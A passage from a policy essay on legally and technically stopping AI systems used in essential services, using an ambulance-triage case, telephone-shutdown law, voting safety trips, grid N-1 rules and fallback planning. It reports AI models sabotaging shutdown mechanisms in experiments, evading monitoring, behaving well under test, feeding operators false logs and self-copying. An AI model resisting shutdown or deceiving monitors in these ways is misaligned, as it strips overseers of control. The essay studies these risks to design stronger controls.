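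Everyone on those platforms lost the ability to call 911 from a mobile phone, including passengers who were not protesting. BART told the phone companies shortly beforehand. It did not notify the federal or state communications regulator in advance, according to CDT's *Emergency Petition for Declaratory Ruling*, which asked the federal regulator to rule on such shutdowns.

In December BART adopted a policy that allowed future interruptions only in "extraordinary circumstances", such as strong evidence that someone would use phones to set off explosives. CBS News reported that the federal regulator had advised BART to require that the safety benefits outweigh the risks. BART would still decide for itself whether the evidence was strong enough, but state legislators thought a judge should decide. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1160* (2012), an analysis of a bill to require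 a court order, argued that cutting off phone service would rarely make people safer, because terrorists' victims need phones too. People trapped in the World Trade Center in 2001 had used mobile phones to reach those outside.

The bill passed both houses unanimously, with BART's support, but Governor Jerry Brown vetoed it. According to NBC Bay Area, Brown objected that having to apply to a court within six hours of an emergency shutdown could "divert attention" from the emergency. Brown signed a revised bill the next year. Techwire reported that it would take effect in January 2014.

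### California's court-order rule

The present law dates from 2017. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1034* (2017), a government body may not interrupt a telephone service that gives access to 911 in order to prevent crime or protect the public, and a phone company may not do so at its request, unless a court has authorised it or an exception applies. A judge may authorise the interruption only after finding that:

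- there is probable cause to believe that someone is using or will use the service unlawfully;
- without immediate action, there will be serious, direct and immediate danger to public health, safety or welfare;
- the interruption is narrowly tailored to avoid infringing free speech and other rights;
- people will still have ample other ways to communicate.

The application must also state that officials have considered the practical disadvantages, including any disruption of emergency communications. The judge can decide after hearing only the government's side. If an approved order would cut off every customer in an area, as BART did, it goes to the governor's emergency office, which decides whether to ask the federal government to carry it out.

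Officials may interrupt service before obtaining a court order if there is immediate danger of death or serious injury, there is no time to go to court, and the interruption would meet the judge's test. They must then apply for the order within six hours if possible and within 24 hours at the latest, explaining any delay past six hours under penalty of perjury. Police dealing with a hostage-taker or a barricaded suspect can have that person's phone cut off without a court order.

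BART would probably have struggled to justify its shutdown under this law. It received detailed information about the protest on 10 August, a day before it acted, so it could hardly have argued that it had no time to find a judge. It would also have had to explain why silencing every passenger's phone was narrowly tailored to a group of protesters. Its best argument would have been that service continued at street level and that passengers could use the intercoms.

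If a judge checks an interruption of service in advance, a mistaken one can be prevented, which matters because a failed emergency call cannot be undone. But the judge must decide quickly, with evidence from only one side. A review afterwards, like the one California's regulator conducts after an electricity shutoff, can draw on what happened, but it can only punish, compensate or change the next decision.

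California's telephone law uses both an advance check and a later review. Customers can ask a court to restore service that officials have interrupted, a safeguard that the California Law Revision Commission's *Government Interruption of Communication Service* (2015) had proposed. When officials use the emergency exception, the advance check can easily become a later review too. BART's interruption lasted three hours. In an emergency that justified an interruption of that length, officials could restore service and still have three hours left to file their application.

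The law also removes much of the phone company's legal risk. A company that relies in good faith on a court order has a complete defence against any lawsuit over the interruption the order authorised. The same defence applies if the company relies on the officials' signed statement that they intend to seek an order, so it can act at once without guessing how the judge will rule. AT&T asked for such protection during the debate over the 2012 bill and supported the bill once the protection was included. The AI Kill Switch Act contains no such defence.

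For AI, the most useful part of the California law may be the application for a court order. An official who had to describe the effect on emergency services before stopping a model would need to find out who used it. The rest would need rewriting. Requiring probable cause of unlawful use makes sense for a telephone in a criminal's hands but not for a model that malfunctions while nurses use it properly. A judge would also need technical advice to assess mismatched logs. The law restrains only the government and companies acting at its request. It doesn't apply to a phone company that interrupts service under its customer contract or to protect its network, so a similar AI law would leave a provider free to suspend its own model without going to court.

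### Automatic shutdown and its two errors

Refineries and chemical plants often have a safety system separate from the equipment that runs the process. Sensors measure conditions such as the pressure in a tank. If a reading passes a set limit, a controller closes valves or stops pumps without anyone's permission. Engineers call this automatic shutdown a trip.

The safety system can fail to trip when the pressure is dangerous, and the tank may burst. It can also trip without cause, which stops production and may create a new hazard, because shutting down and restarting a plant are delicate operations. Perez treats the process plant as the typical case of a "sequenced" shutdown, unlike an escalator, which anyone can stop with one button. Frequent false trips also tempt staff to bypass the safety system.

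Adding sensors can reduce either error, depending on how many must signal danger before the plant trips. If either of two sensors can stop the plant, a single broken one won't prevent a necessary trip, but there are two possible sources of false trips. If both must signal danger, false trips become very rare, but one broken sensor is enough to disable the protection. A common compromise is to install three sensors and trip when any two signal danger.

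The calculation needs four quantities:

- λ, the rate of dangerous failures that nobody notices until the next test, here 0.02 a year for each sensor;
- T, the time between tests, here one year;
- s, the rate of false trips, here 0.1 a year for each sensor;
- R, the time needed to repair a sensor that has given a false signal, here 24 hours, or 24/8,760 = 0.00274 years.

If the sensors fail independently, the results are approximately:

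| Sensors that must detect danger | Chance of failing when needed | False trips a year |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | λT/2 = 0.01 | s = 0.1 |
| Either of two | (λT)²/3 = 0.00013 | 2s = 0.2 |
| Both of two | λT = 0.02 | 2s²R = 0.00005 |
| Any two of three | (λT)² = 0.0004 | 6s²R = 0.00016 |

The failure formulas are averages over the year T between tests. The probability that a sensor has failed by time t after passing its test is about λt, which averages λT/2. When either of two sensors can trip the plant, protection is lost only if both have failed, which has probability (λt)² and averages (λT)²/3. When both must agree, one failure disables protection, so the single-sensor figure doubles. With three sensors, two of which must agree, the failure of any of the three pairs disables protection, which gives three times (λT)²/3.

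Suppose a plant has two sensors and trips only if both signal. If each sensor gives a false signal s times a year and takes R years to repair, the plant gets a first false signal 2s times a year. The probability that the other sensor also gives one before the repair is finished is about sR, so the plant trips falsely about 2s × sR times a year. With three sensors, any two of which can trip the plant, a first false signal occurs 3s times a year and either of the other two sensors can complete the pair, so the rate is about 3s × 2sR.

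These are the simplified equations in ISA-TR84.00.02 (2002), a technical report by the International Society of Automation, without its terms for failures with a shared cause and faults the system detects itself. IEC 61508, the main international standard on the subject, gives the same results by a different method. When either of two sensors can trigger a shutdown, it multiplies 2λ² by two average periods of failure, which are T/2 and T/3 if repairs after a test take negligible time. The product is again (λT)²/3.

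Requiring two of three sensors to agree is a very good compromise on these figures. Compared with a single sensor, it cuts the chance of failing when needed by a factor of 25 and the rate of false trips by a factor of about 600. A system that trips when either of two sensors signals danger is a third as likely to fail when needed, but it trips falsely once every five years, compared with once in about 6,000 years for two of three.

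In the earlier example of a power company, a disaster would cost $500 million and an interruption $10 million. If a dangerous condition arises once every ten years, the expected annual loss is about $2 million when either of two sensors can trigger a shutdown, $1 million when both are required, and $22,000 when any two of three are required.

### Failures with a shared cause

These results assume that sensors fail independently, but real sensors often do not. One technician may calibrate all three wrongly, or one cold night may freeze them all. Engineers commonly model this by assuming that a fraction β of each sensor's failures affects all the sensors at once. IEC 61508's scoring method gives β values of 1% to 10% for sensors. These shared failures add a term, βλT/2, to the chance of failing when needed, and voting does not reduce it.

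With β at 10%, that term alone is 0.1 × 0.02/2 = 0.001. If the same fraction of false signals is also shared, the figures become:

| Sensors that must detect danger | Chance of failing when needed | False trips a year |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Either of two | 0.0011 | 0.19 |
| Both of two | 0.019 | 0.01 |
| Any two of three | 0.0013 | 0.01 |

When shared failures are included, two-of-three voting fails about three times as often as it would if the sensors failed independently, and trips falsely about 60 times as often. It is still much better than a single sensor. But shared failures account for most of the remaining risk, so a fourth or fifth identical sensor would reduce it very little. Under IEC 61508, either-of-two and two-of-three voting would both drop from safety integrity level 3 to level 2. The power company's expected loss with two-of-three voting would rise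 from $22,000 to about $170,000 a year.

Devices of different kinds can fail together if the same people neglect them. The gauge on a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot, north of London, had stuck repeatedly in the months before December 2005, when it stuck again while the tank was filling. A separate switch should have stopped the flow when the petrol reached the top, but it did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the right position. The tank overflowed, and the resulting explosion injured more than 40 people. Poor maintenance had allowed both faults to persist, though they were technically unrelated.

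### Voting on whether to stop an AI system

A voting rule could also limit both errors for AI. In the ambulance case, the provider's engineers, the regulator's technical staff and an outside laboratory might each assess the model, and the provider would suspend it if any two judged it dangerous. No single assessor could then take the rankings away from the dispatchers through overcaution or keep a dangerous model running through complacency.

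But their assessments may not be independent. All three might rely on the provider's logs, run the same published tests, or use the same AI model to help interpret the results. Suppose each assessor misses a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, at least two of the three will miss it in 2.8% of cases. If half of each assessor's misses come from a shared blind spot, the figure rises to 5.8%, compared with 10% for one assessor working alone.

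A pressure sensor also can't act to keep the plant running, whereas Perez points out that a sufficiently capable AI system may act strategically to avoid interruption. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could mislead every assessor at once, and their agreement would then be very little evidence that the model is safe.

Engineers reduce shared failures by using sensors that work on different principles, and AI assessors could do something similar. One could study the provider's logs, another the model's internal workings, and a third could ignore the model's account of itself and compare its rankings with the patients' vital signs when the ambulances arrived. The third assessor might notice worse rankings even if the logs were false, but it would be slow and could not detect a model that was evading its monitoring but still ranking patients correctly.

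The rule would also have to cover an assessor who does not answer. Many plant safety systems treat a sensor that has lost power as if it had detected danger. If a shutdown normally requires two of three sensors to detect danger, either of the remaining two can then trigger it until someone repairs the failed one. If the outside laboratory were closed on a Friday evening and its silence counted as a vote to stop, the engineers' suspicion would be enough to suspend the rankings. If its silence counted as a vote to continue, the engineers would have to persuade the regulator's staff, who might also be unreachable.

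## Can the AI be stopped while the essential service continues?

An operator can switch off an AI system without breaching its continuity duty if the duty covers the service rather than the software, and if there is another way to deliver enough of that service in time. Electricity rules and British financial rules each provide part of a standard for how much service is enough and how soon it must be available.

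### Surviving the loss of one component

Grid operators in Europe and North America must run their networks so that the sudden loss of any single major component, such as a line or a power station, does not overload the rest or start a cascade. Engineers call this the N-1 rule, because a system of N components has to keep working with N − 1. Suppose two identical lines, each able to carry 500 megawatts, supply a city. The operator can send only 500 megawatts through the pair, because either line may have to carry everything alone. With n identical lines, the usable share of the total capacity is

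(n − 1) / n,

which is half for two lines and three quarters for four.

An essential service that met the same standard could carry on after losing its AI model, whether the cause was a bug, a bankruptcy or a safety order. It would then be more exposed to a further failure, as a grid is after losing a line. That is why FirstEnergy had only 30 minutes to return its system to a safe state in 2003. An ambulance service that had switched to its only fallback would also need another one fairly soon.

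A reserve large enough to replace the largest single source of power may not be enough when several sources fail together, as happened in Britain on 9 August 2019. Lightning struck a line north of London, and an offshore wind farm, a gas plant and many small generators disconnected almost at once. The grid operator held about 1,000 megawatts in reserve, but the losses came to nearly 1,900. Automatic equipment cut off about 1.1 million customers to save the rest of the network.

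### A maximum tolerable disruption

British banks must identify their important services and set an "impact tolerance" for each. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the main supervisor of British banks, defines this in its guidance *Impact tolerances* as the maximum tolerable level of disruption, measured in time and by any other relevant metric. The bank sets it at the point where further disruption would threaten its own safety and soundness. The Financial Conduct Authority, which protects customers, also looks for the point of "intolerable harm" to clients, according to Forvis Mazars' *Operational resilience*. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to stay within their tolerances in "severe but plausible scenarios".

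Suppose a bank sets a 24-hour limit on disruption to payments. It could switch off a suspect AI fraud filter on Friday evening, start passing payments through older software on Saturday morning, and stay within its limit. A 99.9% monthly availability target on the filter itself would allow only 43 minutes of downtime.

A limit in hours can hide a great deal of harm, since a one-hour interruption might affect ten customers or ten million. The Association of Corporate Treasurers' *Impact tolerance* quotes the regulators' advice that time alone may be insufficient and that banks could also count transactions or customers. An ambulance service might set a limit of five minutes for sorting urgent calls and eight hours for all others. But each bank proposes its own figures, and a bank with a poor fallback has a reason to propose generous ones.

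An AI-dependent service needs both the N-1 rule and a time limit on recovery. A service that survives the loss of its model, as the N-1 rule requires, could still take a week to recover. If it had only a time limit, it might plan to recover in minutes using a fallback that the same fault would disable.

### Where to apply the stop

The narrower the stop, the less the fallback has to replace. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that engineers have both precise and blunt options at every technical level. On a network they can block one address or cut the connections between many, and in a data centre they can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

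The table compares six places where someone could stop a hosted model. The speeds are rough estimates for a well-prepared company, measured from when it decides to stop, except in the last row, where officials have to force the shutdown.

| Where the stop applies | Speed | Certainty of ending the danger | Harm to unrelated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One capability, such as running code | Seconds to minutes | Low unless engineers know the cause | Small |
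| One user account | Seconds to minutes | Fairly high against one abusive customer, very low if the model is faulty | Almost none |
| One model version | Minutes | High if the fault is new in that version and no copies run elsewhere | Moderate, since every user of that version must switch or wait |
| The whole hosted service | Minutes | High for copies that the provider controls | Severe |
| A data centre | Minutes to hours | Uncertain if the service can move to another site | Severe, even for customers who don't use AI |
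| Its power supply | Hours or longer | Low while backup generators run | Severe, and it may disturb the grid |

OpenAI's *Control Room* gives the best published figure for a narrow stop. It describes a system, announced by the company in November 2026, that tracks the models running on OpenAI's research computers and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system covers research, not the service that customers use, and the 35 seconds exclude the time people spend deciding. At the rate Knight Capital lost money in 2012, a 35-second delay would have cost about $6 million.

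Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself fails. This default is sensible in a laboratory, where a false stop mostly wastes computing time. The ambulance service, however, would have another way to lose the rankings. An independent control system that worked 99.9% of the time would add almost nine hours of downtime a year. A service with a good fallback could probably accept that.

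Perez explains that stopping an AI agent may not stop other software from carrying out instructions the agent issued earlier, and that an agent that loses one tool may try another. This matters little for a model that only ranks patients, because a dispatcher has to act on the list. If the model controlled pumps, the water company would also have to cancel any queued commands.

Systems that keep a service available can also undo a shutdown. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* notes that trading systems and similar software often run in several regions, so traffic may move elsewhere when one data centre closes. Software that handles an official shutdown like any other outage could restart the suspended model in another country within minutes. Operators therefore have to configure automatic switching so that it can start the fallback but can't restart a model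 that someone has stopped on purpose.

### Why cutting the power is slow

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system to stop it. It puts cutting the power last in a sequence of six measures, after monitoring, voluntary disconnection from networks, shutdown by the developer, shutdown by the data centre and compelled disconnection from networks. If the companies refuse to act, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts, which takes time.

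Officials would also have to find the building where the model is running. Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so many more sites could be hosting it, and they are smaller and less visible. Even if officials found the site, cutting its grid connection might do little to stop the model, because on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost grid power.

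Suddenly disconnecting data centres can also affect everyone else on the grid. ZURB's technology newsletter *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* reports that when a power line failed outside Washington, data centres drawing 3.1 gigawatts switched to backup power within about 30 seconds, and lights flickered from Virginia to Chicago. Officials who cut off several large data centres at once might therefore disrupt power to homes and hospitals without stopping the AI, which could keep running on diesel generators.

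*There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a reasonable case for keeping the option of cutting the power anyway. Electricity controls may fail for different reasons than software controls, so even an unreliable power cut could help when everything else has failed. For example, a circuit breaker could still work after a model had disabled its own shutdown software. But Colgan and colleagues also describe an AI agent that feeds its operators false logs so that they see nothing wrong. Nobody would cut the power in that case either, because all these measures depend on someone suspecting a problem.

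The provider in the ambulance case already suspects a fault in its model, and it controls that model, so it doesn't need to cut the power. If the fault came with the latest version, the provider can withdraw only that version.

### What can take over

The ambulance service has four main kinds of fallback, which differ in how much work they can do and in how likely they are to fail along with the model.

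| Fallback | Time to take over | Capacity | What it may share with the suspended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier version of the model | Minutes | Nearly full | Training, some of the weights, provider and host |
| Another provider's model | Minutes if already connected and tested, otherwise days or weeks | Nearly full | Similar training data, and perhaps the host |
| Conventional software | Minutes if the operator has maintained it | Often lower | Data feeds and network |
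| Trained staff | Minutes if they are on duty | Lowest | Screens, telephones and habits formed while using the model |

An earlier version of the AI is the easiest substitute but also the hardest to trust, because developers often make a new version by training an old one further, and a hidden fault may be in both. A 2025 experiment on "subliminal learning" showed that a trait can pass between related models through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Researchers gave one model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers that did not mention owls. A second model trained on those numbers picked up the trait, but generally only if both had started from the same underlying model. The experiment was artificial, but it is a good reason to ask which model a fallback descends from as well as how it behaves in tests.

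Switching to another company's model replaces the weights, but the new model can still share some of the old one's weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, well above chance. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had made them. A replacement model might therefore misjudge many of the same patients.

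The danger may also lie in an ability that many models share, which Anthropic said was true of the exploit behind the June withdrawal. Customers who switched models would then still face the risk. And if the companies behind the old and new models rent machines in the same data centre, an order to close it would stop both models.

Conventional software and trained staff have the least in common with an AI model. Software that follows fixed rules also makes mistakes, but it tends to repeat the same ones, so operators can learn them. It may still need the same network and patient records as the model, so the ambulance service should check those connections before calling its older system independent.

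### Ten thousand calls a day

A hypothetical ambulance service, much larger than the one with 32 ambulances, receives 10,000 calls a day, of which 3,000 are urgent. An AI model normally sorts all the calls. Without it, staff can sort 2,000 calls a day and an older, independent system can sort 1,500.

| Each day without the model | The older system works | The older system shares the fault |
|---|---|---|
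| Calls sorted | 3,500 | 2,000 |
| Urgent calls left unsorted | 0 | 1,000 |
| Other calls left unsorted | 6,500 | 7,000 |

If the older system works, the service can sort every urgent call and 500 others, but 6,500 callers have to wait. If the older system has the same fault as the model, 1,000 urgent calls a day go unsorted.

The better outcome is possible only if someone can recognise the urgent calls before sorting them. If staff and the older system took calls in the order they arrived, they would sort 35% of all calls, including about 1,050 of the 3,000 urgent ones. They would miss the other 1,950, even though they had enough capacity to sort every urgent call.

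A quick opening question, such as whether the patient is awake and breathing normally, could identify many of the urgent calls. Suppose it correctly flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The fallback can handle the resulting 2,700 + 700 = 3,400 calls, and about 300 urgent calls go unsorted. If the question wrongly flags 20% of the others, the fallback can handle only 3,500 of the 4,100 flagged calls, and about 700 urgent calls go unsorted. The service should therefore test the question as carefully as it tests the older system.

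The waiting callers are a growing problem too. The fallback again has 500 spare places on the second day, but these won't be enough if more than 7.7% of the 6,500 people left over from the first day have become urgent cases. A suspension as long as the 19 days without Fable would leave 123,500 calls unsorted, although many callers would find help elsewhere. This fallback might be good enough for a day or two, but a longer stop would need more staff or a second model.

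### Drills, lost skills and idle capacity

An untested backup can fail when the operator needs it. In the early hours of 4 November 1992, the London Ambulance Service's new dispatch software froze because a programming error had gradually filled a server's memory. The backup server, which nobody had tested properly, did not take over. Staff went back to paper, which they had been using weeks earlier. People who had relied on the software for ten years would probably have found that much harder.

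Staff can keep a service open by working by hand, though usually more slowly. In August 2022, a ransomware attack on a company called Advanced disabled the software that most local services used to run NHS 111, England's telephone line for less urgent medical problems. Many call handlers had to use pen and paper. A June 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs pathology services for London hospitals, did more harm. PauseAI UK cites a government statement that the attack delayed more than 11,000 appointments and contributed to a patient's death.

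Drills help with failures that people have rehearsed. When Facebook's network disappeared from the internet for about six hours in October 2021, its engineers said that years of drills for losing individual data centres had helped them restart safely. But they had never rehearsed losing the whole network, and the outage disabled many of the tools they would have used to repair it. There seems to be little research on how often an essential service must practise to keep a manual fallback reliable.

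There is better evidence that skills fade. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using AI to spot growths called adenomas. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. But the doctors were experienced, and the comparison covered only a few months before and after AI was introduced.

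In a 2014 simulator study of 16 airline pilots, most could still handle the controls well after years of relying on automation, but the pilots had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Ranking patients is closer to those mental tasks than to moving the controls, which suggests that nurses need regular practice even if they remember the procedure.

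Practice and spare capacity cost money. To handle the other 1,000 urgent calls a day without the older system, the large ambulance service would need 50% more staff capacity. If one nurse can sort 50 calls in a shift, the service would need 20 more shifts a day, or 7,300 a year. At £300 a shift, keeping these staff in reserve would cost about £2.2 million a year.

Electricity customers already pay for spare capacity on a much larger scale. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states and Washington, DC, agreed to pay $16.1 billion for power plants and other resources to be available in the year from June 2026. It bought about 19% more capacity than it expected to need at the peak. If the extra capacity cost the same per megawatt as the rest, it accounts for about $2.6 billion, or $38 for each of the 67 million people PJM serves.

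Reserve nurses could keep their skills by sorting one call in every twenty by hand and comparing their ranking with the model's. At 500 calls a day, this would take ten shifts at the same rate. The comparison would also give the service its own evidence of how well the model was working.

### Making the fallback a legal duty

PauseAI UK has drafted a clause for Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would oblige operators of essential services to prepare for a stop. They would have to:

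- identify the functions that are essential to the service;
- be able to run those functions in degraded mode if a system that uses machine learning becomes unavailable or needs isolating;
- be able to disable or isolate the system, on their own judgement or when an authority directs them to;
- ensure that the essential functions continue during and after a stop;
- periodically test the degraded mode and the means of stopping, and report the results to the authority.

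Much like the N-1 rule, the clause applies regardless of why the AI system is unavailable. It would also weaken the incentive to keep a dangerous system running. PauseAI UK argues that the means of stopping AI systems needs constant upkeep because models are becoming harder to contain. It cites tests by the government's AI Security Institute in which models' success rate at copying themselves rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025.

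The draft doesn't require the fallback to be independent, so an operator might name a second product built on the same model. It also doesn't specify how much of the service must survive, how quickly the fallback must start, or what interval "periodically" means, though detailed regulations could set these numbers.

The testing requirement covers the degraded mode and the means of stopping, but not the duty to keep essential functions going while the operator uses both. An operator could pass by testing the off switch on a spare machine and separately rehearsing the degraded mode on paper. Switching off the live model during a quiet shift, with nurses ready to take over, would be a much better test.

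Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service during an AI-related interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. Each sector's rules would set the level. This would fill the largest gap in PauseAI UK's draft. Perez says existing continuity law imposes no such duty, which seems right for the American rules the article cites. British banks are already close to having one, because their impact tolerances apply to the service whatever causes the disruption.

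Perez also wants safeguards that do not depend on AI. Equipment controlled by an AI agent would carry a manual stop that anyone nearby could use without a password. Institutions would keep offline copies of essential records and practise restoring them. The law would require a delay before some irreversible actions, such as a large transfer of money, so that a person could intervene. The supervising authority would need its own plan for working without the systems it might order stopped.

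A fallback without AI cannot share the suspended model's weights or training, but it may handle far less work. In the large ambulance service, staff alone could sort only a fifth of the calls. The service could keep enough staff and conventional software for the urgent calls and use another provider's model for the rest. If both models had to stop, callers with less urgent problems would wait, but the most seriously ill patients would still get through.

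### Tasks that no fallback can match

PauseAI UK's clause would require operators to "ensure" that essential functions continue, which may be impossible for some tasks. A bank's fraud filter has to check each card payment in a fraction of a second, so staff cannot take over from it. When a bank's own systems are down, card networks can approve or refuse payments under preset rules. Customers can still pay, but the bank has to accept more fraud or refuse more honest customers.

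Other tasks are beyond what people can do, even if the service slows down as much as it can. The infrastructure companies that lost Mythos in June could still look for weaknesses in their software, but probably not as thoroughly, and attackers may have kept other models. A service may also have started doing something that was impossible before. An emergency line that uses AI to translate calls in a hundred languages at three in the morning has no earlier team of interpreters to bring back.

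For such tasks, the operator can keep a second, independent model or plan a reduced service. A bank might lower its limit on card payments, and an emergency line might keep telephone interpreters for its ten most common languages. Stopping the AI will still cause harm wherever these measures fall short, but the operator can at least estimate that harm before an emergency.

Services can also outgrow a fallback that was once adequate. The large ambulance service can sort 3,500 calls a day without its model, so a 17% rise in urgent calls would use up its spare capacity. The model would handle the extra calls easily, and staff might not notice the problem until someone switched the model off. A regulator could require the service to compare its urgent calls with its fallback capacity every year, and to add nurses or software before the spare capacity runs out.

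## How can a statute require both continuity and the power to stop?

A fallback takes over only after someone decides to stop the model, and that person will want to know whether the law permits stopping it and who will pay.

Perez argues that any law on halting a machine has to settle four questions: what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. In June 2026 only the first had a clear answer, because Anthropic could cut off access to its models. The company and the government disagreed about the other three. Perez considers the last central to the dispute, since each side thought it should make the final judgment about whether the model was safe.

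### What people can stop

A model asked to send an email only writes a request. A separate program, which holds the password to the email account, sends the message. Perez points out that this program is conventional software, so revoking its password stops it from sending email, whatever the model writes.

A statute could require either a model that obeys shutdown instructions or controls that the model can't alter, and the second is much safer. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues that Perez cites, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even after explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Most models resisted more when the researchers put the instruction in the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that take priority over anything a user types. These artificial tests don't show how often models resist in ordinary use, but a legislature has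 little reason to rely on a model's obedience when it can require a control outside the model.

Perez would require a working way to stop an AI agent at every point where someone could halt it, including the provider, the operator and the cloud company. If one switch fails, another may work, but each extra switch is also one more that somebody can misuse or attack.

The statute should also cover how the system stops. When an American court halts work at a dangerous workplace, federal law lets people wind it down "in a safe and orderly manner". For an AI agent, the same standard could require someone to cancel its queued commands and hand its unfinished cases to staff.

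A legislature could instead leave continuity and shutdown to contracts. Some customers already add terms resembling a kill switch to their agreements with AI vendors, according to TechTarget. *Silicon Valley can't own the Pentagon's kill switch*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that the US government should keep the right to stop a mission-critical military system, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one, and continue essential operations during a dispute with the vendor. Such a contract would cover both continuity and the power to stop. But the Pentagon can bargain for these terms far more easily than an ambulance service can, and a contract between two companies doesn't bind a regulator.

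### Who may stop it, and when a court reviews the decision

Federal rules assign emergency shutdown in American process plants to qualified operators. Other workers, even if they notice the danger first, generally have only the right to refuse work that could kill or seriously injure. California went further after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Refineries there must let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one, as Perez explains.

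An AI statute could divide the decision in the same way. Any engineer at the provider, or any nurse at the ambulance service, could recommend a stop, and a named duty manager could order it without first consulting the chief executive. Giving everyone the power to order a stop would be faster but would invite misuse. Washington's transit authority did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks, and ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. London's railway byelaws instead impose fines on people who set off an emergency system without reasonable cause.

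Fines are less effective at deterring a stranger on the internet from sending a false shutdown order. Perez describes a case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because someone had changed their display name to match the owner's. A statute that creates a power to stop an AI system must therefore also require proof that the order is genuine.

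Existing law offers several models for giving officials the power to stop a facility. Under American workplace safety law, an inspector who finds an imminent danger at a plant needs the Secretary of Labor to ask a federal court to close it. The Clean Air Act lets the environmental regulator issue its own order, lasting up to sixty days, when a lawsuit would be impracticable. The EU's Seveso Directive, on major industrial accidents, requires governments to prohibit a plant from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

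Reviewing a shutdown in advance could delay it for hours while a judge tries to understand mismatched logs, but reviewing it only afterwards could leave a hospital without its software for weeks. A reasonable compromise is an official order that takes effect immediately but lapses after a few days unless a court confirms it. California similarly lets officials cut off a telephone before applying to a judge, provided they apply within hours. A provider doesn't currently need a court's permission to suspend its own model, and requiring permission would mainly add delay. Its customers should be able to challenge the decision afterwards.

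### What evidence, and when the system may restart

The wording of the trigger determines how early anyone can act. The American bill requires an incident that "has occurred", while Alex Sobel's British clause would have required only reasonable grounds to believe there was an emergency. The legislature has to choose how much evidence of danger is enough and what happens while the danger is uncertain.

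According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI's responders must pause the activity that triggered an alarm unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The activity is therefore paused if they don't respond or can't tell what is happening. A legislature could adopt that default for services with a working fallback, but it would be dangerous for a hospital that has none.

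A short stop needs less justification than a long one, so the statute could require more evidence as time passes. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require the provider to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency would coordinate emergency containment if necessary, and would then have the authority to obtain the information it needed to find the cause. Decisions after the first day would therefore be based on an investigation rather than a suspicion.

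The rules on restart can give the last word to any of several parties:

- The provider knows the model best, but it loses money every day the model is off.
- A regulator has no such interest, but it may face more criticism for restarting a dangerous model than for keeping a harmless one switched off.
- An independent assessor avoids both problems, if one is available who understands the model and does not depend on the provider for business.
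- An expiry date prevents a stop from continuing through neglect, but it could also bring back a model that nobody has repaired.

Whoever decides, the provider must be able to meet the conditions for returning the model to service. Engineers can explain the mismatch in the logs, correct the fault or remove the version that contained it, and repeat the tests that failed, but they can't prove that the model will never evade its monitoring again. A staged return would limit the damage from a mistake. For example, the ambulance service might first see the rankings on a separate screen while the nurses continued to sort patients themselves.

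### Whose knowledge counts

Perez argues that with AI agents, knowledge of the risk and the harm is scattered among developers, operators and users, and that the law has no means of combining their accounts. The provider's engineers understand the model, for example, while the nurses know what happens to patients without it. Perez would give supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence behind a stop, so that an official could check the logs without relying on the company's description of them.

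Operators of essential services also need a way to inform a decision to stop a model, but a hearing is unrealistic when the decision is urgent and falls outside office hours. They could instead file a page with the provider and the regulator every year, stating what they use the model for, how long their fallback lasts and whom to call at night. Anyone considering a stop could read those pages in minutes.

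The same list would also work for sending warnings. A statute could require notice before a stop, at the same moment, or as soon as possible afterwards. Advance notice is best for the ambulance service, which could call in another nurse, but a delay could be disastrous if the model is already doing harm. Notice should normally come first, with an exception for emergencies. It should also be sent through a channel that the suspect model cannot read, because an AI agent that handles an operator's email might otherwise receive advance notice of its own shutdown.

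### Which duty prevails

Legislatures have four main ways to rank a continuity duty against a power to stop.

| Rule | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity prevails until an official orders a stop | No customer loses a service because one company is nervous | Engineers who suspect a fault must wait for officials who know less |
| Stopping always prevails | Everyone knows the answer immediately | A modest fault could shut down a system that a hospital cannot replace |
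| The less harmful course prevails | It gives the best result when people have full information | Nobody can apply it confidently within an hour |
| A stop ends the duty to supply or use the AI system, while the duty to deliver the service continues | The provider can act at once, and the operator still has a reason to prepare | It works only if there is a fallback |

The fourth rule seems best for most services, because it removes the legal contradiction without excusing the operator from serving the public. But it doesn't create a fallback where none exists. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Someone halts the agent, but the plants need days to recover and people have no other supply. No ranking of duties would help them by then, so the law has to require the fallback in advance.

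### A safe harbour that is neither too weak nor too strong

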